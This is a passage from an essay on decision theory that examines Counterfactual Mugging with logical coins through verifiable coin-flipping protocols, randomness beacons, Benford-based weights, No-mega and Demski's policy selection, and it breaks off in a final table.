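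### Flipping a coin by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) showed how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin without meeting. In Blum's example, Alice and Bob have just divorced and want to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear from Alice that the coin she tossed came up tails.

1. Bob multiplies two large prime numbers of a suitable kind and sends Alice the product, *n*.
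2. Alice picks a random number *x* and sends Bob the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*. This is her commitment.
3. Several numbers have squares that leave this remainder. Half of them are of one type and half of another, and anyone who has the number can quickly work out its type. Bob guesses the type of Alice's number.
4. Alice reveals *x*, and Bob checks it against her commitment. The result is heads if he guessed right.

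No amount of computation will tell Bob the type of *x*, because Alice's message is equally compatible with both types. Alice could cheat by revealing a number of the other type with the same remainder, but if she knew one number of each type, she could easily factor *n*. So Bob is safe from cheating only if factoring is hard for Alice. Blum's numbers had 160 digits, and he didn't expect Bob's factors to stay hidden for more than five years.

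An agent dealing with a far more powerful predictor should therefore take Alice's part and let Omega guess, and Omega asks for money if it guesses right. If Omega made the commitment, it could factor *n* and reveal whichever type it liked. As the guesser, Omega might still cheat by supplying an *n* for which every possible number is of one type. Alice guards against this by challenging Bob eighty times to produce a number of a type she picks at random, and a bad *n* passes with probability 1 in 2^80.

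All of this relies on Blum's assumption that both players have true random number generators. If Omega can foresee which *x* the agent will pick, it will guess right every time. Alice also learns the result before Bob can check it, so she may be tempted to hang up. Blum has the players sign their messages so that a judge can force them to finish.

*RANDGENER* (2023) describes the classic version for many players, in which everyone publishes a commitment to a random value, then reveals it, and the values are combined into one result. A single unpredictable value can be enough to make the result unpredictable, but the last player to reveal sees the result first and may refuse to reveal their value. If a refusal leads to a fresh draw, an Omega that can refuse once raises its chance of asking from one half to three quarters. On average, paying then still gains $2,425 with the $10,000 reward but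 loses $45 with the $120 reward.

### Public beacons

A *randomness beacon* publishes new random values at regular intervals. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022) lists the standard requirements for a beacon run by many parties: nobody can predict or bias its values, it keeps producing them, and anyone can verify them. Bentov and colleagues note that the beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relies on a trusted operator. Other beacons spread the trust among many participants.

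*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that could serve as a model for choosing a position in pi verifiably. The protocol stops the owner of a private dataset from showing auditors only its best items. The owner first registers hashes of all the items with several independent servers. A later value from the drand beacon, a network that issues a random value every three seconds, then determines which items to reveal. Omega could likewise register its stakes, its range of positions and the parity on which it asks for payment, and let the next beacon values pick the position.

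But Omega could make many draws and contact the agent only after one that came out even. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much such repetition helps a cheating data owner. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditors see 100, the chance that they see no bad item is 35 per cent with one draw and 88 per cent if the owner can pick the best of five. Their remedy is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand. An honest server accepts only one registration under that name, and the auditors ask the servers directly what the owner registered, so the owner can't quietly abandon a bad draw. The agent likewise needs assurance that Omega made only one draw.

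Drand's values are unpredictable only to people with limited computing power. Each value comes from a digital signature that a minimum number of the network's members must produce together. Only one signature is valid for each round, so the network's public key already determines every future value, which makes each value a logical coin. An Omega with enough computing power could calculate a value years ahead and time its offers accordingly.

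Bentov and colleagues studied a beacon based on Bitcoin, whose participants compete to add blocks to a shared record. They prove that someone with a fraction *p* of the computing power and an unlimited budget can bias any random bit drawn from the record by at least *p*/12. If the bit comes from a single block, someone with a quarter of the power who can discard one unwelcome block raises the chance of the preferred result to 56.25 per cent. That would turn the $120 offer into an average loss of $3.75.

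*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a beacon whose randomness doesn't depend on computing power being limited. The experimenters send pairs of entangled photons to two stations 110 metres apart and measure them. The correlations between the results show that they weren't fixed in advance, provided that no signal travels faster than light and the measurement settings are independent of the equipment. In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

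A powerful Omega could still attack this method. The raw results are uneven, and turning them into fair bits requires a separate random seed, which comes from drand. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) warns that someone who knows such a seed in advance may be able to bias the raw output to match it. The public record also relies on hashes, which an Omega with enough computing power could forge. An Omega that foresaw every physical event, including the measurement settings, could defeat any of these methods just by choosing when to make its offer.

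### Visible code and private coins

A fair draw assures the agent that Omega didn't choose the question because of its answer, but it doesn't show that Omega would have paid her if the digit had been odd. She could check that by inspecting Omega's source code, which would reveal whether it makes the offer unconditionally, how it predicts her, and whether it contains an instruction to pay.

However, the code doesn't show that the draw was fair. If the number 10,000 is written into the program, its author may have looked up the digit first. Visible code also lets an agent rewrite herself to suit Omega's method of prediction, as Dai pointed out.

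Private randomness in the agent has a different effect, because it limits what Omega can predict about her. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether you will flee to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for you there. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) notes that tossing a coin Death can't predict gives you a chance of escape.

An agent has less to gain from randomising in Counterfactual Mugging, because she wants Omega to foresee that she will pay. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) reports two rules for agents who randomise in Newcomb's Problem. Robert Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for them, while Scott Aaronson's fills it with the probability that the agent will take one box. If Nozick's rule is applied to an agent who pays Omega with probability *p*, she loses the reward unless she always pays. Under Aaronson's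 rule, her policy is worth $4,950*p*, so she should also always pay. Randomising helps her only if Omega gives the full reward to anyone more likely than not to pay. Paying just over half the time is then worth about $4,975, or $25 more than always paying.

The randomness also has to be real. Neal imagines someone who makes a decision based on whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. This feels random to a person who hasn't done the sum, but a predictor that simulates the person's thoughts would do the same sum. The predictor might even have to simulate the flight of any coin the person tosses. An agent who uses a sum like this to pick her number for Blum's protocol has no protection.

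### Settling control by a draw

A checked draw can also help two bargainers who would each gain from handing over control, like Dai's paperclip and staples maximizers. Suppose the parity of a digit decides whether Ann or Ben controls a fund, and the winner can take $100 or give the other person $120. If they agree beforehand that the winner will give, each expects $60 instead of $50.

Suppose there is a probability *c* that Ben has secretly calculated the digit. If he has, he will sign only when Ann is going to lose. Her average from signing falls to $60 × (1 − *c*), so she should refuse if *c* is above 1/6, and they lose a bargain that would have been good for both. If they sign first and a beacon then decides who gets control, neither can know the result in advance, and each gains the extra $10 on average. With Dai's far larger stakes, the paperclip maximizer should sign unless it is almost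 certain that the other side has cheated.

In the discussion under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, one of Nesov's reasons for keeping control was that both maximizers could calculate the digit. A quantum toss also removes this reason, because neither side can calculate the result beforehand. On Nesov's view, they should therefore choose their joint plan without knowing it.

A random draw doesn't help once one party has control and knows what its universe can produce. A paperclip maximizer in that position would only give up half its expected paperclips by tossing a coin for control. If the two parties agree before the draw but can't bind themselves, the winner still has to decide whether to hand over control when it has nothing left to gain.

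### The choice after a fair draw

If the draw has been checked, the person Omega asks for $100 has one less argument for refusing. She can't say that the reward was impossible, because the beacon could have picked an odd digit. She also doesn't need to fear that Omega routinely profits from people like her. The participant in the 2012 discussion took this as a reason to pay, because he already accepted paying with an ordinary coin and a fair logical coin is then equivalent to one.

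Someone who refuses in the ordinary case has no reason to follow him. She can verify every step of the draw, agree that she had an even chance of $10,000, and still keep her $100. Similarly, in the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice still has to decide whether to show a Low card even if the pack was shuffled fairly.

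## What weight to give the outcome that did not occur

If a beacon or a die picks the digit, the draw gives odd and even a probability of one half each. In Logical Counterfactual Mugging there is no draw, and the one half comes only from the agent's ignorance. With Nesov's stakes of $10,000 against $100, almost any weight on the outcome that did not occur favours paying, which makes it easy to miss how much the choice of weight can matter. Scott Garrabrant built an example in which the stakes nearly balance, so the weight decides the answer.

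### The first digit of a tower of twos

In Garrabrant's version, Omega's source code calculates the first digit of 2^2^2^2^2, which equals 2^65,536 when evaluated from the top. If the digit is even, Omega shows the agent this code and asks her for $10. If it is odd, Omega predicts whether she would pay if it were even, and gives her $9 if it predicts that she would. The number has 19,729 digits, and the agent already knows that the first is 2.

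Garrabrant has her go through a series of suppositions before she answers:

1. She pays. The number still begins with 2, so she loses $10.
2. She refuses. The number still begins with 2, and she loses nothing.
3. The number begins with an odd digit. She asks what the world would then be like.
4. In that odd world, Omega supposes that the digit is even and works out whether she pays.
5. In the odd world, she is someone who pays when asked, and she gets $9.
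6. In the odd world, she is someone who refuses, and she gets nothing.
7. She doesn't know the first digit. She asks what probability she would give to "even".

She can't learn from the code what happens in the odd world. For all she knows, Omega would not exist if the number began with another digit, and if nobody plays this game in the odd world, she should probably keep her $10. Garrabrant assumes that she examines the odd world and finds Omega there, running the same code. This is a substantial assumption at his stakes, because even with the favourable weights he later uses, she has to be more than 71 per cent sure of it before paying is worthwhile.

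He also assumes that her supposition and Omega's are inverses, so that changing "even" to "odd" and back again returns to the real world. This assumption could fail if supposing an odd digit also changes how she does arithmetic. Supposing an even digit might then restore the digit without restoring her arithmetic, in which case Omega would be predicting somebody else.

The first six suppositions give her the payoffs but no way to weigh one world against the other, so Garrabrant needs the seventh. The digit is even in the even world and odd in the odd world, so going by the facts of either world would put all the weight on that world.

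### Which numbers to compare it with

Garrabrant takes the weight from Benford's law, which favours low first digits. Scientific American's *What Is Benford's Law?* gives an everyday example: if you asked many people how many friends or followers they have on social media, nearly half the answers would begin with 1 or 2. Under the law, the share of numbers with first digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). For the four even digits, this comes to

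0.1761 + 0.0969 + 0.0669 + 0.0512 = 0.3911.

"Even" therefore gets 39.11 per cent and "odd" gets 60.89 per cent. The policy of paying is worth 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10, or about $1.57. If each got 50 per cent, the policy would be worth −$0.50.

The law is a theorem for powers of two. Each doubling adds the same irrational amount to a number's logarithm, so the fractional parts of the logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fractional part determines the first digit. A number begins with 2 if its fractional part is at least 0.3010 and below 0.4771, an interval that covers 17.6 per cent of the range.

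But 2^65,536 isn't only a power of two. It belongs to other classes as well, and they give other weights:

| How the agent classes the first digit | Weight of "even" | Average from paying |
|---|---|---|
| A question with two possible answers | 50% | −$0.50 |
| One of nine equally likely digits | 44.4% | +$0.56 |
| The first digit of a power of two | 39.1% | +$1.57 |
| The next in the series 2, 4, 16, 65,536 | 75% | −$5.25 |
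| A digit she has calculated | 100% | −$10.00 |

Paying is the better policy if the weight of "even" is below 9/19, or about 47 per cent, so whether she should pay depends on the choice of class. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*. The last row has to be taken seriously, because anyone with a pocket calculator can multiply 65,536 by log₁₀ 2. The answer is about 19,728.3018, and its fractional part is just large enough for 2^65,536 to begin with 2. The agent can arrive at 39.11 per cent only if she forgets this product but remembers that powers of two tend to begin with low digits.

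Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, propose a rule for choosing the class. Their example is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, whose first digit nobody will probably ever know. For a quick estimate of the probability that this digit is 1, they think the only reasonable answer is log₁₀ 2, or 30.1 per cent, which comes from treating the number as a power of three.

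Their algorithm looks for a class of statements that includes the one in question and that a short program can describe. It then checks whether another short program can pick out a part of the class where true statements are noticeably more or less common than in the class as a whole. It gives this difference more weight when many cases have been checked, and less when finding it takes a long program. If a simple class passes these checks, the reasoner is unlikely to guess better by switching to another.

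This supports Garrabrant's row of the table over the others. The series 2, 4, 16, 65,536 has only four members, too few for the gap to mean much, whereas one can check thousands of powers of two. But the support depends on a time limit, as it does with digits of pi. Given enough time, a short program can calculate each first digit, so the class of powers of two fails the test and the agent returns to 100 per cent. The rule selects a class for a reasoner of a given speed, but it doesn't determine how slow an agent should pretend to be when Omega asks for $10.

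### Asking why Omega used this number

The suggestion to ask why Omega chose one number over another began as a reply to Garrabrant, and it also helps against rigged games. If Omega might have used a digit of pi instead of a tower, the agent has to combine Benford's weights with some fifty-fifty cases. At Garrabrant's stakes, paying is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that Omega was choosing among towers is above about 24 per cent.

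This is an improvement because the alternatives given weight are now ordinary ones, in which Omega picked a different number and every number has its true first digit. Whether Omega would exist in them is now a question about Omega's habits, about which she might have evidence.

This reply makes sense of her weights, but Omega's prediction still involves an impossible world. If Omega had picked a number that begins with 3, its code would require it to work out what she would do if that number began with an even digit, which is as impossible as before. The reply also makes sense of her weights only if Omega could have used a different number. If it would have used this tower whatever happened, there are no other numbers to spread the weight over.

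### Belief and caring

Another reader modelled the mugging as two worlds and stipulated that the agent cares about them equally. Garrabrant answered that this is fine if that is part of the problem, but that otherwise nobody has explained why the two worlds get equal weight. He meant his tower to show that the agent should sometimes care about them unequally.

Talking about caring here means taking a position on what a probability is. Wei Dai's post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four interpretations. If only one possible world is real, probabilities may be beliefs about which one it is. If all of them are real, they may be beliefs about which one you are in. They may also measure how real each world is, or how much you care about it. Dai found something arbitrary in all four, because you have nothing to base the weights on before you observe anything. He leaned towards the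 last, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

Garrabrant explains the caring view in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* with a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. He cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. He would therefore rather receive a dollar in the heads futures, though he isn't hoping for heads.

For a physical coin, this view makes paying look natural. Seeing tails tells the agent which world she is in but gives her no reason to stop caring about the heads world, so she gives up $100 here for the sake of $10,000 there. Someone who treats probabilities as beliefs about the one real world has to explain why she should still act on the probability she gave heads before she saw tails.

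The caring view loses this advantage with a digit, because there is no world in which 2^65,536 begins with 3 to care about. One of Garrabrant's readers asked him whether he cares about worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 as much as worlds where it is 7. The reader added that the worlds where the digit has its true value are exactly the worlds where 1 + 1 = 2, so it would be strange to care about the former only a tenth as much as the latter. Garrabrant replied that he still uses ordinary probabilities for logical uncertainty and reserves caring for uncertainty about which world he is in. He said he might change his mind if he came to believe that inconsistent universes exist.

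The distinction in his title supports the same conclusion. He calls a belief *terminal* if it is a basic weight that a person gives to some worlds. A belief is *instrumental* if she holds it because she thinks it follows from her basic weights, and she can be wrong about that. The 61 per cent probability of an odd first digit is an instrumental belief, and finishing the multiplication shows it to be mistaken. So an agent who weighs worlds by how much she cares about them could consistently pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when it uses the tower.

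A payer can still appeal to Slepnev's successor argument. That argument is a reason to make a successor care about the odd world, but it won't persuade a successor that has never cared about that world.

A reader of Dai's post raised a more general objection. If weights only express what a person cares about, why not care only about the worlds where everything turns out well? Dai asked in reply whether the reader would put all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. Anyone who would refuse already cares about the worlds where they lose. The reader called this a good point. Dai's answer works because people care about ordinary worlds where they are unlucky. Most people don't care in the same way about a world where arithmetic is different, so the answer gives the payer little help with the tower.

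Garrabrant's own figure, 39.11 per cent, seems to be a degree of belief, even though he writes about how much to care about the odd world. He derives it from how often powers of two begin with an even digit, which doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Proponents of the belief view have to specify *which* earlier belief should count, and this is difficult even for physical facts. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another 2009 post, replaces the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you to pay. If it is red, Omega gives the same amount to anyone who would have paid had it been blue. You have spent years investigating the marble, and your estimate of the probability that it is red has gone up and down. Omega then shows you a chart of prices from a prediction market on the question that you didn't know existed. Paying is the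 better policy only if the probability of red is above one half, so whether you should pay may depend on which date's price you use.

Nesov replied that the problem requires an unusual kind of probability. Normally one estimates how likely something is given everything that led to the question. Here one has to estimate how likely the marble's colour would seem to someone who had not learned it from Omega, so looking into the urn afterwards doesn't count. He noted that courts face a similar difficulty in avoiding hindsight bias, since a judge who knows that a crash occurred still has to decide how likely it looked to the driver. But Omega doesn't specify whose estimate to use or at what moment, as the law does.

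The bets an agent would accept don't settle the right weight, partly because they can mix beliefs with values, as Matolcsi (2026) shows in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and each time make her forget the waking. Suppose that at each waking she can choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random draw succeeds with probability *p*. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the offers are equally attractive at *p* = 1/3. If the second chocolate adds nothing, they are equally attractive at about 0.38. She can be sure of all the facts and still not know which odds to accept until she decides how much she values a forgotten chocolate. Even when values don't affect her bets, her odds on the first digit of 2^65,536 change once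 she calculates it, and her bets don't show which of those odds she should use with Omega.

### A parity read off a calculator

The agent may also have read the answer from an instrument instead of working it out. Nesov devised a thought experiment called Counterfactual Calculation to compare these two kinds of knowledge. A test asks whether a formula Q, which is too complicated to work out by hand, is even. You think odd and even are equally likely until you type Q into a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. It shows "even", and you write that down. Omega then asks what it should write on your test sheet in the case where the same calculator showed "odd" for the same formula, and it will write whatever you say.

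There is a good argument for each answer. You are 99 per cent sure that Q is even, and a different display couldn't change Q, so you should tell Omega to write "even". But if the calculator had shown "odd", it would probably have been right, so you should tell Omega to write "odd". The table gives the share of test sheets that end up correct, counting all the ways the calculator might have behaved:

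| Instruction to Omega | If Q is even | If Q is odd | Average at 50/50 | Average at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write "even" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 99% |
| Write "odd" | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

One of Nesov's readers worked out the 50 and the 99 for an updateless agent, who should therefore say "odd". The last column shows that an agent who updates her belief about Q but still counts every display the calculator might have shown is exactly indifferent between the two answers. The display makes Q 99 times as likely to be even as odd, but an "odd" display is also 99 times less likely if Q is even, so the two effects cancel. She prefers "even" only if she ignores how rare the other display is, or if she has further evidence that Q is even.

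The same reader doubted that there are two kinds of knowledge here. When you work out in your head that 2 + 2 is even, you also rely on an imperfect calculator, your brain. If another version of you had got a different answer that way, you would still want that version's test sheet to match it. Nesov partly agreed, but replied that you need some procedure for thinking about your own errors and just have to run it. He took logical uncertainty to be about the conclusions you haven't reached yet, not the chance that your reasoning malfunctions, and he didn't see how to combine the two smoothly.

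How often the calculator errs matters, though the reader seems right that it makes no difference whether the calculator is made of silicon or neurons. A calculator that is sometimes wrong can show "odd" for an even Q, so there may be real test sheets for Omega to fill in. If Q is even, a perfect calculator never shows "odd", so no sheet depends on what you tell Omega. You then lose nothing by following the 50/50 weights, whereas following them in Logical Counterfactual Mugging costs real money.

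The two also disagreed about what kind of weights the table contains. The reader treated the 99 per cent as the share of worlds in which the calculator works, and the 50 per cent as a belief about mathematics, since Q is even either in every world or in none. This resembles Garrabrant's distinction between caring and logical uncertainty. Nesov rejected the reader's view because the possible worlds he had in mind include some in which 2 + 2 = 5.

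### Predictors who reward refusers

Garrabrant's agent has to check that Omega would exist in the odd world. She might also ask who else could have appeared in this world. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader invented No-mega, an equally honest predictor that asks for nothing and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have refused to pay Omega.

Let *p* be the prior probability that you will meet No-mega, and 1 − *p* the probability that you will meet Omega. Paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only while *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33 per cent. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475. The threshold is lower in Garrabrant's tower, where a No-mega who pays refusers $9 makes refusing better once *p* reaches about 15 per cent.

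*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues that an updateless agent isn't justified in setting *p* to zero and ignoring No-mega when Omega appears. If she updates on having met Omega, she should explain why she doesn't also update on the coin, which would make her refuse to pay. If she doesn't update, *p* stays the same.

With Dai's urn, an updateless agent could respond to each draw as an ordinary agent would, because its response to one draw didn't affect its payoff after another. No-mega removes that independence by rewarding people, in worlds where Omega never appears, for how they would have responded to Omega.

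One answer is that No-mega doesn't belong in the problem. A thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory, and whoever sets it may rule out distractions. If No-mega is allowed, so is a being who pays $50,000 to everyone who betrays their partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no puzzle of this kind would have an answer. Excluding No-mega is reasonable, but it amounts to judging the agent's policy from a moment when she knew that Omega was coming and didn't know how the coin would land. In Nesov's story she never has such a moment, because she learns both at once.

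Paul Christiano's answer doesn't depend on the puzzle's rules. He argued that a real agent would start with a broad prior over possible worlds, and would pay because predictors like Omega are more likely than predictors like No-mega. One argument that Omega is more likely uses a prior that halves a world's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. A description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega's game, so it should be longer. The agent only needs Omega to be slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega to justify paying, so two extra bits would be enough.

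That settles the case of a No-mega who offers $10,000, but a large reward takes very little space to write down. A hundred extra bits divide a world's weight by about 10^30, and a reward worth $10^35 more than makes up for that. Some readers were reminded of Pascal's Wager, where a tiny chance of an enormous reward is supposed to govern how one lives. The usual answer is that imaginary beings who reward refusing are cancelled out by others who reward paying. This requires the prior to treat the two sides alike, which description lengths don't guarantee. As Matolcsi points out, a description's length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived language a short program can describe the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room.

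A comment quoted in the discussion of *in defense of open minded udt* warns that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably not learn, because something odd in the prior will make it obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods." The reply was that ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too, since one might avoid apples all its life if it gives a high prior to a god who rewards this after death, and that a reasonable prior should protect both kinds of agent. This is fair for the god of apples, since no observation during life counts against it. No-mega is different because an ordinary Bayesian can stop worrying about it once Omega appears, while an updateless agent who starts with *p* at 40 per cent refuses Omega however certain it becomes that No-mega isn't there.

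## How much to work out before fixing a policy

An updateless agent that keeps its earliest beliefs may refuse Omega forever because of a No-mega it once took seriously. It seems sensible to let the agent learn more before it chooses a policy, but it has to stop before it works out the digit of pi, because an agent that chooses its policy after that refuses to pay. Slepnev's UDT1.5 doesn't determine when the agent should stop, because the agent's makers supply the logical prior ready-made. *Open problem thin logical priors* poses the problem of finding a prior that a computer can calculate, that includes only a fixed set of mathematical facts, and that still yields reasonable conclusions about what each choice would lead to.

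### Between a remote digit and 1 + 1 = 2

A reader commenting on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined an Omega who asks you for $1 and would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4. An agent unsure about this would hardly know what a prime number is, and might not understand the offer either. Demski wanted an agent ignorant enough to pay when the offer depends on a hard fact, but not so ignorant of the problem's structure that it acts randomly. He saw no natural line between these two levels of ignorance. The reader eventually decided that one probably shouldn't pay when the offer depends on the second prime.

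Demski's own example was a bet on whether a large pseudo-random number is prime. People know many shortcuts for judging this, and he asked how many of them the agent should use. Suppose the number is close to 10^100, and Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and gives $10,000 if it is prime. About one number in 230 is prime at that size, and each factor the agent rules out raises the chance:

| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
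|---|---|---|
| Its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| Also that it is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| Also that 3 doesn't divide it | 1.30% | +$32 |
| Also that 5 and 7 don't divide it | 1.90% | +$92 |
| That it is composite | 0% | −$100 |

The agent should refuse at first, pay once it has ruled out 3 as a factor, and refuse again when it finds a factor. But stopping its reasoning after checking 3 would be arbitrary.

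The agent may also be unable to tell how hard a fact is. One commenter modelled this with proofs of different lengths. The agent searches short proofs, and the predictor searches medium ones, which are enough to simulate the agent. Only a long proof settles whether the digit is even or odd. For each act, the agent adds the payoff if the digit were even to the payoff if it were odd, then picks the act with the highest total it can prove. It can prove that paying brings −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. To prefer refusing, it would need to prove that the predictor rewards refusers too. The predictor would then have a medium proof of the digit's parity, but no such proof exists, so the agent pays.

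However, the agent doesn't know that the digit is hard. As far as it can prove, a medium proof might show that the digit is odd, in which case the predictor would reward everyone. It pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Demski thought that a logical inductor might learn from experience which facts are hard. The commenter replied that the agent could then spend a short, fixed time choosing a program and run it afterwards. Demski worried that after so little time the inductor's beliefs might be bad enough to make it choose a terrible program.

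### Policy selection

Demski had already described a method of this kind in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, whose prices for mathematical statements improve the longer it runs:

1. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, up to an early stage.
2. It lists some programs. Each takes the inductor's prices at a much later stage as input and returns an act.
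3. It uses the early prices to estimate how well things would go if it ran each program.
4. It selects the program with the highest estimate, except in occasional rounds when it selects one pseudo-randomly to find out how the others do.
5. It runs the inductor up to the later stage, gives those prices to the selected program and does what the program returns.

A policy chosen at the early stage can depend on later prices that aren't yet known, just as someone can write "if the thermometer shows frost, wear a coat" before looking at the thermometer.

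The list of programs has to grow slowly, because on a long list the highest estimate based on early prices will often be too high. If the list is short enough to check, a trader can profit by betting that the top programs will do worse than their estimates, and these bets bring the estimates down.

Suppose Omega makes two offers at Nesov's stakes, one on the 20th decimal digit of pi and one on the 10,000th. The digits are 6 and 8, so Omega asks for $100 both times. At the early stage, the agent has had time to work out the 20th digit but not the 10,000th, and at the later stage it knows both.

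| | 20th digit | 10,000th digit |
|---|---|---|
| Early price of "even" | 99.9 cents | 50 cents |
| Early estimate of paying | −$89.90 | +$4,950 |
| What the selected program does | Refuses | Pays |
| Actual result | $0 | −$100 |

The agent knows the 10,000th digit by the time it pays, but the selected program doesn't use that knowledge here. If somebody offered a straight bet on the same digit, the early stage would select a program that checks the later prices first, as UDT1.5 would.

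If the agent fixed its policy at a still earlier stage, it would pay on both digits, and if it fixed it at a late enough stage, it would pay on neither. The agent can have some information about a digit and still pay. At these stakes, it pays as long as the early price of "even" is below about 99 cents. In Garrabrant's tower, where Omega asks for $10 on even and gives $9 on odd, the price would have to be below about 47 cents.

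### What it solves and where it fails

Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out what the predictor has put in the opaque box, so it is tempted to take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the box empty. But if the early stage is short enough for the predictor to follow, the predictor can foresee which program the agent will select, so the agent does best to select one that takes only the opaque box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take only that box, the program can take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. With $1,000 in the visible box, this adds almost $50 on average.

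In XOR Blackmail, a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster has happened or the agent would pay on getting the letter, but not both. An agent that pays gets letters whenever there is no disaster, while one that refuses gets them only after a disaster. Paying does not change the probability of a disaster, so the early stage selects a program that refuses.

The method probably fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses in a round where the agent selects a program pseudo-randomly. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is bad. It would then cross only in those rounds, so the troll would blow up the bridge every time it crossed, and crossing would be bad. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing is bad" is provable, then crossing is bad.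 By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing is bad, and it stays off a bridge that would have been safe. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and a reader doubted that it works. If it does, fixing the policy at an earlier stage doesn't help, because that stage also gets longer from one round to the next and the agent eventually finds the proof during it.

Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" because it depends on choosing a good early stage but offers no guidance on how to choose one. An earlier stage makes the agent pay on easier digits, but its beliefs about everything else are worse, and the agent takes longer to start behaving sensibly. His results cover only long-run behavior. A reader suggested letting a still earlier stage decide how to use the early one. The reply was that this adds protection against learning too much, but the agent then makes its first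 decision knowing even less. I think the reply is right, since somebody still has to choose when the first stage ends.

### Handing control to a stronger agent

Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, also from 2017, gives a reason why this difficulty doesn't arise with a physical coin. In the models where updateless choice has a precise definition, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observation, so it never becomes more capable. It can list an act for everything it might see, which takes about a million entries for twenty coin tosses, and its later selves only have to look up the right entry.

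When the agent is also learning mathematics, its later selves are more capable than the one that chooses the policy. The early agent can't list all the discoveries its later selves might make, so it has to give control to a complicated program it doesn't fully understand. Garrabrant calls this problem robust delegation and compares it to people wanting a more powerful AI to do what they intend. He thinks the agent can remain stable only if a single "center of control" guides it throughout. This center has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent has to keep using its greater abilities on the center's behalf.

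With the two digits of pi, delegation is easy because "pay for the 10,000th digit" is a single instruction. It becomes difficult when the program must handle offers that were not anticipated at the early stage. Demski noted that the useful programs in his examples are short and rely mostly on the later prices. For instance, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the later price of "the other player cooperates". He would have liked good programs to have a structure that people can understand, but his method picks whichever program scores best. It also locks that program in. The program might be able to look for better policies, but nothing guarantees this.

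Delegation is less risky in the cases that *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls all-upside, where every version of the agent gains. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, the early stage only has to rank taking one box as the better policy, which doesn't require accurate odds. In Counterfactual Mugging, which is mixed-upside, the probability the early stage assigns to "even" determines whether paying is worthwhile, so a poorly chosen stage can do more harm. Policy selection treats both kinds of case alike, though Demski thought a separate mechanism for each might work better.

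### What the predictor leaves unchanged

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) questions whether there is any impossible world for the agent to care about. It considers a *universal inductor*, which is roughly a logical inductor that sees no theorems and learns only from the facts it is given. Omega will use a distant binary digit of pi, with a reward of $2 and a payment of $1. An inductor that has run for long enough and seen enough of the earlier digits is almost certain of the distant one. If it expects the digit on which Omega gives the reward, the agent adopts a policy of paying when asked, which costs it nothing and wins $2. If it expects the digit on which Omega asks for money, the agent adopts a policy of refusing. When the two results are equally common, the agent averages $1, compared with 50 cents for always paying. Dai's agent gained the same advantage by checking the digit.

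If the digit were different, the agent's calculation might be different too, but Omega would have to change more than that one calculation. The traders inside the inductor calculate pi in many ways. Some use encrypted methods, some use methods nobody has discovered, and some check themselves for errors. Omega would have to change all their results and everything connected with them. If it changed only the most obvious ones, it would be tampering with the agent's beliefs. The post compares this to predicting what you would do if you believed that the moon was about to hit the earth, and suggests that you probably can't control that version of yourself.

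This is a good objection to a predictor that alters the agent's code. It doesn't show that an agent should wait before choosing its policy, because an inductor that has run this long has already worked out the digit.

The post's other example is more useful for deciding how much to learn. A first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75 per cent of the time. Omega gives $2 if the second bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 if it had been 0. The agent may look at the first bit beforehand. Whether it should do so depends on what Omega imagines when it asks what the agent would have done. The averages are:

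| Policy | Omega leaves the first bit as it was | Omega always imagines that the first bit was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
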